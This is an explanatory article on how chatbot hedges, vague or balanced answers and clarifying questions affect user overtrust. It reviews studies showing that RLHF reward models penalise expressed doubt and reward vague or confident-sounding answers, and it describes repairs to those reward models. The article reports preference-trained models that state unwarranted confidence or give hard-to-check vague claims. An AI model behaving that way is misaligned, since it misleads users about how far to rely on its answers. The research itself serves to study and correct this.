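# Hedging, clarifying questions and overtrust in chatbots

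## What hedges, balanced answers, clarifying questions and overtrust are

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. Its answers are often right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly, so users look to the wording for signs of how far to believe an answer. Chatbots hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), set out both sides of a question, and ask users what they mean before answering, as careful human advisers do. Researchers in human–computer interaction have begun to ask whether these habits protect users from overtrust, the belief that a system is more able or better informed than it is, or add to it. Training may also affect these habits, because developers steer chatbots towards answers that people prefer, and people may prefer some habits to others.

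### One request, five answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend a smart lock that has a keypad and can be on the door within a week. The user doesn't say whether they will fit it themselves or pay someone else to. Suppose also that the chatbot favours a lock called the Model A, which takes two weeks to arrive, so any answer recommending it is wrong.

An unhedged answer, such as "Order the Model A and fit it yourself," doesn't indicate how likely it is to be wrong. Users tend to judge that for themselves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people took unhedged statements as confident ones.

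An explicit hedge is wording that indicates an answer may be wrong. With one, the answer becomes "I'm not sure, but the Model A should arrive in time." The user now knows that the answer may be wrong about the delivery date, but not how likely an error is, since "not sure" could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in two.

A vague answer makes broad, non-specific claims that are hard to prove wrong, such as "A good smart lock adds convenience and security, and many models are quick to install." *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates vagueness with a question about the benefits of exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. A vague answer can seem modest, but it gives the user no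 idea how likely an error is. It also leaves little to check. A user can check "the Model A should arrive in time" against the shop's delivery page, but has no similar way to check "many models are quick to install."

A balanced answer sets out several positions without choosing one: "Fitting the lock yourself is cheaper. A locksmith costs more but is less likely to damage the door. Either can work." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company published to describe how its models should behave, includes examples of such answers. The recommended reply to a user who asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder gives the advantages of each, and the reply to a question about raising taxes on the wealthy gives the case on both sides. OpenAI rules out balanced answers where no valid opposing view exists, calling them "false neutrality". For example, the model should simply say yes when asked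 whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A balanced answer shows the user that there are reasons for different choices, but it can still be factually wrong. In the lock example, hiring a locksmith may not be possible this week if every locksmith in town is busy.

Or the chatbot may begin with a clarifying question, which asks about the user's needs before giving an answer: "Would you rather fit the lock yourself or have someone do it?" The user prefers to fit it alone, so the chatbot recommends the Model A as easy to fit. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an answer like this in an experiment in *Is That Clear?* The advice respected the person's wish to install the lock, but it gave a delivery time of two weeks when the deadline was one week away. Unlike a change of wording, a clarifying question can improve the answer, because it gives the chatbot more information. But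 the user can't tell from the question whether the chatbot checked the delivery date.

However, it may raise perceived understanding, which is how well users think the chatbot has grasped what they want. Zheng and colleagues measured this by asking people how much they agreed that "the assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me". Human listeners create a similar impression when they check what a speaker meant, which is part of what linguists call grounding. In the lock example, the impression would be half right, because the chatbot knew the user's preference but broke the deadline.

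Some of this behaviour is company policy. OpenAI recommends clarifying questions to help avoid pursuing the wrong goal, and expressions of uncertainty to limit the damage from mistakes. The company revised the document containing these recommendations in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Trust and reliance

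Trust is a user's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, such as ordering the recommended lock straight away or looking up the delivery date first. Overtrust means trusting the system too much, and overreliance means accepting answers that are wrong.

Overtrust and overreliance can occur separately. A user overtrusts without overrelying if they believe a chatbot is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 70%, but still look up every delivery date out of habit. Another user may know that three answers in ten are wrong and still accept them all, because returning a lock is free and checking is tedious. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the motives that affect reliance independently of trust, and they treat overreliance strictly as behaviour.

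Stated trust in AI correlates moderately with reliance on it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, stated trust correlated at 0.425 with the tendency to follow the system's recommendation, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they distrusted it for its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The researchers' explanation is that the students judged AI to be poor as a source of knowledge but good on the social side of asking for help.

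*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker mismatch. Students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, 61% of them still adopted the chatbot's answer. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

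The study's design explains part of this. The fifth question was one the student had felt least confident about, and the researchers estimated that across all the groups about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The chatbot's fifth answer was also correct for roughly half the participants, so adopting it was not always a mistake. Even so, 61% is well above 40%. In the questionnaire, students rated the chatbot overall, whereas on the fifth question they were deciding whether to take one piece of advice when they had little other basis for an answer.

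Zheng and colleagues found no detectable difference in general trust in the assistant between people who had answered clarifying questions and people who had not, but those who had answered them accepted more of its responses unchanged. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this effect. By contrast, logs of real conversations record what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

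### Why accepting many answers is not in itself overreliance

A user can accept more of a chatbot's answers than another user does and still overrely on it less. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. One user accepts only the 90 right answers, which is an acceptance rate of 90% with no overreliance. A more sceptical user accepts only 60 answers, but these include all 10 wrong ones.

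Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and objected that two common measures don't show whether the advice was correct. The agreement fraction is the share of cases in which a user agrees with the advice, and the switch fraction is the share in which a user changes an earlier answer after seeing it. Counting only cases with wrong advice helps, but someone who had already settled on the Model A before the chatbot recommended it ends up with the wrong lock whether or not the advice influenced them. An older scoring method counts this as overreliance. A stricter method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only people who began with the right answer and gave it up.

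Requests for changes are ambiguous too. A person who asks for a different lock may have noticed the missed deadline or may just dislike the look of the Model A. So Zheng and colleagues read people's written requests to see who had named the error, rather than classifying acceptance as overreliance or revision as underreliance.

Measures of reliance that researchers built for simpler systems are also hard to apply to chatbots. One of these, weight of advice, is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. If a user guesses that a lock costs £100, the system's estimate is £200 and the user settles on £150, the weight is 0.5. The method requires a first answer, one piece of advice and a final answer, all on the same scale. A chatbot asked to choose between two options may argue for both and recommend neither, and Ibrahim and colleagues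 ask what reliance would mean in that case. Their framework matches features of chatbots to measures that might suit them.

| Feature of chatbots | Difficulty for measurement | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Use over many turns | No single moment of decision | How much users adopt over a session; influence turn by turn |
| Long answers, partly right | People may rely on one sentence and ignore the next | Acceptance part by part; amount of editing; similarity of meaning |
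| Use for many kinds of task | Success means different things | Whether the user reached the goal, with later follow-up |
| Personal or open-ended questions | No correct answer to compare with | Goals reached, well-being, later behaviour |
| Fluent, persuasive text | Good prose is hard to tell from a correct answer | Reliance set against actual correctness; checking behaviour when researchers plant errors |

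One proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome when a question has no correct answer. Relying on the chatbot and getting the desired result is appropriate reliance, and relying on it without getting that result is overreliance. Underreliance means not relying on the chatbot and missing a result that only the chatbot would have brought. These definitions can be applied to advice about a career or a quarrel with a friend, but they let luck affect the judgment. If a courier loses a lock that the chatbot was right to recommend, the buyer has overrelied by this definition. When an answer can be checked, as with a delivery date, it is safer to judge reliance by whether the user accepted something wrong.

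### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot attaches "80% sure" to ten answers and eight of them are right, its confidence is well calibrated on those ten. The hedge can still be useless for judging any one of them, because it is the same on the right answers and the wrong ones.

Discrimination is how well a user, a model or a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that marked every right answer "90% sure" and every wrong one "80% sure" would have perfect discrimination, since a user who learned the pattern could throw out every error. It would still be poorly calibrated, because none of the answers marked 80% would be right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the reverse case, in which a model that is right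 60% of the time gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and so has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

The same holds for words. A chatbot that opened every answer with "I'm not sure, but" might lower a user's inflated opinion of it in general, but the hedge would not help the user decide whether to check the keypad or the delivery date.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) defines two gaps between people and a model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments, people tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

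### How training on preferences works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare its answers to the same request and choose the one they like better. The second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF is now one of several training stages; another rewards answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics.

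The usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the flat answer about the lock a score of 1.5 and the hedged answer 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the flat answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make people's actual choices more probable, so if people had picked the hedged answer, the gap between the two scores would shrink.

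This process favors true answers only as far as the people comparing answers notice and care whether they are true. Someone who does not look up the delivery date may prefer the flat answer because it sounds confident, and the reward model will learn that preference too. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague answers may also benefit, because claims that are hard to prove false are penalized less.

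For each habit, the evidence has to show whether it raises users' estimate of the model above what the model's performance warrants. A higher estimate alone does not show this, because the habit may also improve performance. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time when it answers at once and 80% when it asks a clarifying question first, and the question raises users' estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 90%. The improvement in accuracy justifies ten points of that increase, and the other ten are overtrust.

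## Why a show of doubt or interest could raise trust

A hedge could make a buyer trust a chatbot less or more. If the chatbot says, "I'm not sure, but the Model A should arrive in time," the buyer may take the hedge as a warning and look up the delivery date. Or they may decide that the chatbot says when it is unsure, and stop checking answers that come without a hedge. A clarifying question could also have either effect. "Would you rather fit the lock yourself?" shows that the chatbot lacks a piece of information, but it also suggests that the chatbot has understood everything else. Whether the extra trust is a mistake depends on how reliably the chatbot hedges when it is unsure and asks when it lacks information.

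### A worked example with hedges

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. It hedges 70% of the wrong answers (14) and 10% of the right ones (8). Of the 22 hedged answers, 64% are wrong, compared with 7.7% (6) of the 78 unhedged answers.

In general, let e be the share of all answers that are wrong, h_w the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge, and h_r the share of right answers that carry one. Bayes' rule then gives

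$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{e\,h_w}{e\,h_w + (1-e)\,h_r}, \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no hedge}) = \frac{e\,(1-h_w)}{e\,(1-h_w) + (1-e)(1-h_r)}$$

Hedges justify more trust in the unhedged answers when they are well targeted, meaning that they coincide closely with the errors. Here they are, so a user should trust the unhedged answers more than the chatbot's overall accuracy of 80% suggests. Raising the estimate to 92% for those answers is not overtrust, because 92% of them are right.

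Now suppose the chatbot hedges half of its answers at random. Each half contains 10 errors, so hedged and unhedged answers are both wrong 20% of the time. A user who still assumes the hedges are well targeted expects an unhedged answer to be right 92% of the time, rather than 80%, and so overtrusts all 50 of them. The same user expects only 36% of the hedged answers to be right. Across all 100 answers, the user therefore estimates the chatbot's accuracy at about 64%, well below the true 80%. A questionnaire about the chatbot in general would show too little trust, even though the user is too ready to accept half of its answers.

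Experience might partly correct this user. Someone who looks up the hedged answers will find that four out of five are right and may start to ignore hedges. They have less reason to look up the unhedged answers, so errors there can go unnoticed. A hedge works like an alarm that stays silent when an answer is unhedged. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separates two responses to an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent.

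Real chatbots' hedges can help users spot wrong answers, but a missing hedge is little evidence that an answer is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put factual questions to five open-weight models, which hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, the same as in the worked example. Unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, only slightly below the rate of about 44% for all attempted answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that hedges helped people judge an AI partner's moves only when the hedges were accurately placed.

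### Do warnings on some items raise belief in the rest?

The idea that hedging some answers raises trust in the unhedged ones has a close parallel in research on news. Social media companies cannot check every story, so fact-checkers may have approved a headline without a warning or never seen it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argued that readers will treat the missing warning as some evidence that the headline passed a check. In their model, a reader starts with a belief about a headline, a guess at how likely fact-checkers are to have looked at it, and a guess at how often they make mistakes. Whatever these values are, a reader who follows Bayes' rule believes a headline less when it has a warning and more when only other headlines have warnings.

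The researchers tested this with 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These changes are small, but about a fifth of the people the researchers asked said headlines without a warning had been checked and verified.

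The effect was larger with a bolder label. In a second experiment, the researchers stamped "FALSE" across three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. People were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines when no headlines were stamped. When some were stamped, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. A third group also saw "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. In that group, the increase for unstamped headlines disappeared and reversed slightly.

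By analogy, a chatbot could mark the answers it has good grounds for as well as the doubtful ones, so that plain wording would no longer imply approval. The analogy is imperfect because fact-checkers don't write the headlines, whereas a chatbot produces both the answer and the hedge. The second experiment also began with an explanation of what the stamps meant and how many headlines had been checked. Chatbot users usually get no such explanation, so they may not think an unhedged answer has passed a test.

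### How listeners judge speakers who hedge

A user may also conclude that a chatbot that admits doubt is careful in general. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment with witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes how people judged two witnesses to a car accident. They at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

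In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of being right when they have no other information. Once people can see how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they judge the witness by that instead. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

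If people judge chatbots the same way, hedging should reduce trust at first and help only after an error comes to light. A buyer who discovers that the Model A takes two weeks should be more forgiving if the chatbot had said "I'm not sure" about the date. A buyer who never finds out has no reason to trust the hedging chatbot more than a confident one. Hedging should therefore add little trust in a brief experiment without feedback, and more in long use where users check some answers. A chatbot that hedges everything should lose this benefit once users notice the habit.

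### What a hedge changes

The linguistic study of hedges began with how people categorize things. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used the term for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff started from evidence that people treat categories as matters of degree. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken a better example than a penguin. If so, statements about categories can be true to a degree, which Lakoff represented with numbers from 0 to 1, and a hedge changes that degree. For example, "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, but "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is a bird without question.

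"Sort of" changes the claim itself, and a speaker can still be certain that a chicken is sort of a bird. "I'm not sure, but" leaves the claim the same and shows that the speaker is less committed to it. Lakoff discussed such phrases only briefly, near the end of the article, and credited the linguist Robin Lakoff with observing that "I suppose", "I guess" and "I think" produce a hedged assertion.

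Chatbot users may miss this difference. "The Model A arrives in roughly a week" and "I think the Model A arrives in a week" both sound cautious, so a user might consider the chatbot candid in either case, though only the second indicates that the chatbot could be wrong.

Some hedges also display knowledge. In Lakoff's example, calling Richard Nixon "technically" a Quaker implies that he met the definition but lacked something else that matters to being one. A speaker has to know a fair amount about Quakers and Nixon to use the word properly. This is a reason to expect some hedges to make a chatbot seem expert, although Lakoff's theory concerned when hedged sentences are true, not what listeners think of the speaker.

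Even a plain expression of doubt is an imprecise signal. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability an AI seemed to assign to its answer. For English expressions, the two figures were on average 23 percentage points apart. Italian and Hindi speakers also read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than English, French or German speakers did. Users can therefore misjudge hedged answers even when a chatbot hedges the ones most likely to be wrong. In the worked example, a user who takes "I'm not sure" to mean a one-in-five chance of error will overtrust the hedged answers, which are wrong 64% of the time.

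### Why a question can make a subject feel closed

Grounding is the most useful theory for understanding clarifying questions. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argued that a contribution to a conversation requires both saying something and having evidence that the listener has understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Her query shows that she was unsure of the last few words, and suggests that she understood the rest because she asks about nothing else.

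According to Clark and Brennan, people stop checking for understanding once both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They also try to keep their combined effort low, and every extra turn adds to it. A nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that fits can be enough to show understanding. A reply that doesn't fit reveals the misunderstanding, as when Chico Marx takes "Where can I get a hold of you?" as a question about where he is ticklish.

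In the lock example, the chatbot asks only who will fit the lock, which suggests that it has understood the keypad and the deadline. The buyer answers, and the recommendation respects that answer. In human conversation, this would be good evidence of understanding, so the deadline seems settled. Raising it again would take another message, and Clark and Brennan point out that typing takes more effort than speaking. The recommendation can still miss the deadline, as it did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

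Clark and Brennan also imagine a father teaching a game to a five-year-old. The child thinks he understands, but the father still has doubts and keeps testing him. A chatbot user is in the father's position but may see less reason to keep testing. A confused child tends to give replies that don't fit, but a language model has learned to produce fitting ones, so a fitting reply is weaker evidence of understanding from a chatbot than from a person. This comparison extends the theory, which Clark and Brennan developed for conversations between people.

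The type of question also matters. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, distinguish requests to clear up what someone has said from follow-up questions, which ask for more and imply that the listener has understood so far. They mention a test based on putting "OK" before the question. A follow-up sounds natural this way ("OK. Would you rather fit it yourself?"), while a request to clear something up sounds odd ("OK. Do you mean a lock with a keypad?"). Many of the questions chatbots ask about a user's needs are follow-ups, and grounding theory predicts that these will raise perceived understanding more than an admission of confusion would.

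### A worked example with questions

Clarifying questions, too, are evidence that a chatbot noticed a gap only if it asks them selectively. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests lack a detail the chatbot needs. A selective chatbot asks a question about 24 of these and about 7 of the 70 complete requests. When it asks, there is a 77% chance that something was missing, compared with 9% when it doesn't. Another chatbot asks a question every time. Something was missing in 30% of those cases, the same share as in all requests, so its questions are no evidence that it noticed a gap. Even if its answers improve, a user who credits it with spotting the missing detail is misreading a question it would have asked anyway.

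The models that Sadi and colleagues tested answered nearly all complete questions, but they also answered most questions that lacked a key detail. The researchers asked each of 142 questions in full and again without the detail. Removing Geronimo's name, for example, left "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models responded to 33.7% of the incomplete questions with a request for clarification or a refusal. A request for clarification was therefore a strong sign that something was missing, but a direct answer was only a weak sign that the question was complete, since 40% of the questions that the models answered lacked a detail, compared with 50% of all the questions in the test.

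### Predictions to test

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge warns about one answer | Users trust that answer less and check it more | Checking stays the same |
| A missing hedge implies approval | An unhedged answer gains trust when other answers carry hedges | The same answer earns equal trust with or without hedges elsewhere |
| Hedging marks a careful speaker | After an error, users forgive a chatbot that hedged it more than one that didn't | Both chatbots lose the same amount of trust |
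| A question reveals ignorance | Users feel less well understood and check more | Users feel better understood, or check less |
| A question helps to establish understanding | Users feel better understood and overlook errors on points the question didn't raise | Users catch those errors as often as they would without a question |

Many simple experiments cannot test the second prediction because they show one group a hedge on every answer and another group none, so nobody sees an unhedged answer alongside hedged ones. To test it, researchers have to show everyone the same unhedged answers and vary only whether the other answers carry hedges, as Pennycook and colleagues did with headlines. They also have to record how often the unhedged answers are right.

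## How preference training treats hedged and vague answers

Hedged and vague answers can both sound cautious, but only a hedge lets the user know that the answer may be wrong. The reward models researchers have tested usually score hedged answers lower than plain ones, and often score vague answers higher than specific ones. Chatbots trained on these scores during RLHF should use fewer explicit hedges and make more claims that are hard to check.

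### Early evidence of a penalty for doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with opening phrases such as "I think it's", so the scores depended on the wording, not on whether the capital was right. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the usual RLHF formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain wording and doubt corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that people would choose the plain wording.

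People's actual choices were far less lopsided. The researchers searched four of the datasets behind this reward model, where each entry pairs a chosen text with a rejected one. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain texts. They also slightly preferred plain wording to emphatic certainty, so they were avoiding doubt rather than rewarding bold claims. These figures can't show that raters rejected texts because of the hedging, since hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

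Zhou and colleagues also looked at the language models themselves. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version that OpenAI had trained on example answers both expressed doubt more often than certainty. The version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but their chat versions had both kinds of training, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

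### The order a sound reward model should follow

Reward models have since become much better at telling good answers from bad ones, but the penalty for doubt has remained. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, started from the order in which a reward model that can do a task should score four versions of an answer:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is an added hedge. Suppose the Model B lock would arrive in time and the Model A would not. "Order the Model B" should score highest, followed by the same recommendation with a hedge, then a hedged recommendation of the Model A, and finally an unhedged recommendation of the Model A.

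A reward model with this order makes hedging worthwhile only when an answer is likely enough to be wrong. If the chatbot has a probability p of being right, hedging earns a higher score on average when

$$p < \frac{r(I+U)-r(I)}{[r(C)-r(C+U)]+[r(I+U)-r(I)]}$$

Suppose a confident right answer scores 3, a hedged right answer 2, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. Hedging then raises the chatbot's expected score whenever its chance of being right is below two-thirds. But if a hedge lowers the score of wrong answers as well as right ones, hedging lowers the expected score no matter how unlikely the answer is to be right.

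The reward models in the study mostly followed this second pattern. Fein and colleagues tested them on more than 27,000 questions on school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. The models scored a plain version of each answer ("The answer is…") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). Accuracy was the share of questions on which the right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Hedging only the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

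| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | After the repair described below |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Zhou and colleagues had tested only one of the five models in the table, the OpenAssistant model. It has the smallest penalty, but it was already close to chance on these questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. The other four are newer and far more accurate.

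The reward models departed most from the proper order on wrong answers. Skywork Llama 8B led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, yet on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without a hedge only 0.7% of the time. On nearly three-quarters of these questions, it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. But on one set of general-knowledge questions, the Allen Institute's model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. The penalty for hedging therefore depends on the subject as well as the wording. The study used only one hedging phrase.

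### Removing the penalty from inside the reward model

A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues found that they could remove most of the penalty by deleting one pattern from the activations, without retraining the model. The method has five steps:

1. Write each answer twice, once plainly and once with the hedge, keeping the question and the answer the same.
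2. Run both versions through the reward model and record the activations at the end of the text, just before the model computes a score.
3. Average the activations of the hedged versions, average those of the plain versions, and subtract the second average from the first. Scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, d, that represents hedging.
4. For any new answer with activations h, work out how far h extends along d and subtract that part:

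$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (d^\top h)\,d$$

5. Let the reward model compute the score from what is left.

In a toy case with only two activations, a hedged answer might be (3, 4), the plain version (1, 4), and the hedging direction (1, 0). Subtracting each answer's component along that direction leaves (0, 4) for both, so they get the same score. Real models have far more activations, and a hedge affects them slightly differently from one answer to the next, so some difference remains after the subtraction.

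After the repair, Skywork Llama 8B tended to favour plain wording on academic questions where it could identify the right answer and hedged wording where it couldn't, as a sound reward model should. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version on 65.4% of the questions it could answer and 33.7% of those it got wrong, compared with 99.7% and 98.6% before the repair. The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where Skywork Qwen 8B still favoured the plain version on 60.8% of the questions it got wrong.

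Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1% after the repair. In the 257 cases where the repair changed which answer scored highest, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly favoured answers averaged 3.29 and the previously favoured ones 2.40. This suggests that the direction captures doubt in general, not just the phrase "I'm not entirely sure", although the difference is modest.

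### Rewards for stated confidence

Reward models show a similar bias when an answer states its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, between 0 and 3 for one copy and between 7 and 10 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the benchmark marked the answer as good or bad.

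Unlike Fein and colleagues, this group also examined language models after training. They asked four models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The two without preference training gave widely varying ratings, while their trained counterparts gave mostly high ones. One trained model had been through standard RLHF and the other through direct preference optimization, which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model.

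The researchers then ran RLHF themselves on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Standard training generally made the models more accurate but worsened their calibration. Two changes to the reward reduced this problem. One retrained the reward model on answers with random confidence scores, so that it favoured high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B trained this way had a calibration error 6.44 points lower and an accuracy 2.73 points higher than with standard training.

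The other change leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

In this formula, r̂ is the answer's score without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 ends up with 4.6 when the chatbot states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. A poor answer that scores −1 ends up with −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence now raises the final score only for answers that score above the running average.

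Changing the reward in these experiments changed how the trained models stated confidence, which is good evidence that biased rewards can cause overconfidence. However, both repairs use people's choices or the reward model's own scores to measure quality, rather than factual accuracy. A persuasive false answer that scores above average would still get a higher reward for stating high confidence.

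Removing a direction from the activations was also riskier for stated confidence than for hedges. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label that each reward model favoured (low, medium or high) and whether the model had identified the right answer. Removing the direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B. The Llama model's preference for high confidence was evidently mixed up with information about correctness, and the removal took out both. Subtracting half as much left its correlation at 0.35.

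### Why vague answers score well

To test vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differed in little besides how specific they were. They had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to cover more topics in less detail, and then rewrite the vague version to be specific again at about the same length. They compared only the two rewritten versions because rewriting can change a text in other ways, which could skew a comparison with the original.

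They used two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the vague answer higher. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the reward model and the majority of human judges disagree:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

N is the number of pairs. For each pair, m is 1 if the model scores the vague answer higher and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 if the human majority prefers the vague answer and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration here means disagreement with people, not a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Both measures are necessary. If people prefer the vague answer in 30 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it in a different 30, the skew is the same but they disagree in 60 pairs.

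The reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs, and their scores went against the human majority's choice in more than half. For a question about how researchers in language processing had studied the generation of clarifying questions, people preferred an answer that described particular techniques, while the reward models gave a higher score to a list of broad headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges".

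This evidence is narrower than the evidence on hedges. The test used 100 research-style queries. People wrote 78 of them, all about language processing, and the researchers generated the other 22 on similar subjects. Three of the researchers judged the answers because the questions required expert knowledge. They agreed well with one another, but experts may be unusually impatient with generalities, and someone choosing a smart lock might welcome a broad overview. The results also don't apply to balanced answers, because a balanced answer can be specific about each position.

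The four reward models also shared the Skywork training set of human and synthetic comparisons, so their results are not independent evidence. But the researchers had three commercial chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge the same pairs. The chatbots also favoured vague answers more than people did, which makes it less likely that the problem is confined to one dataset.

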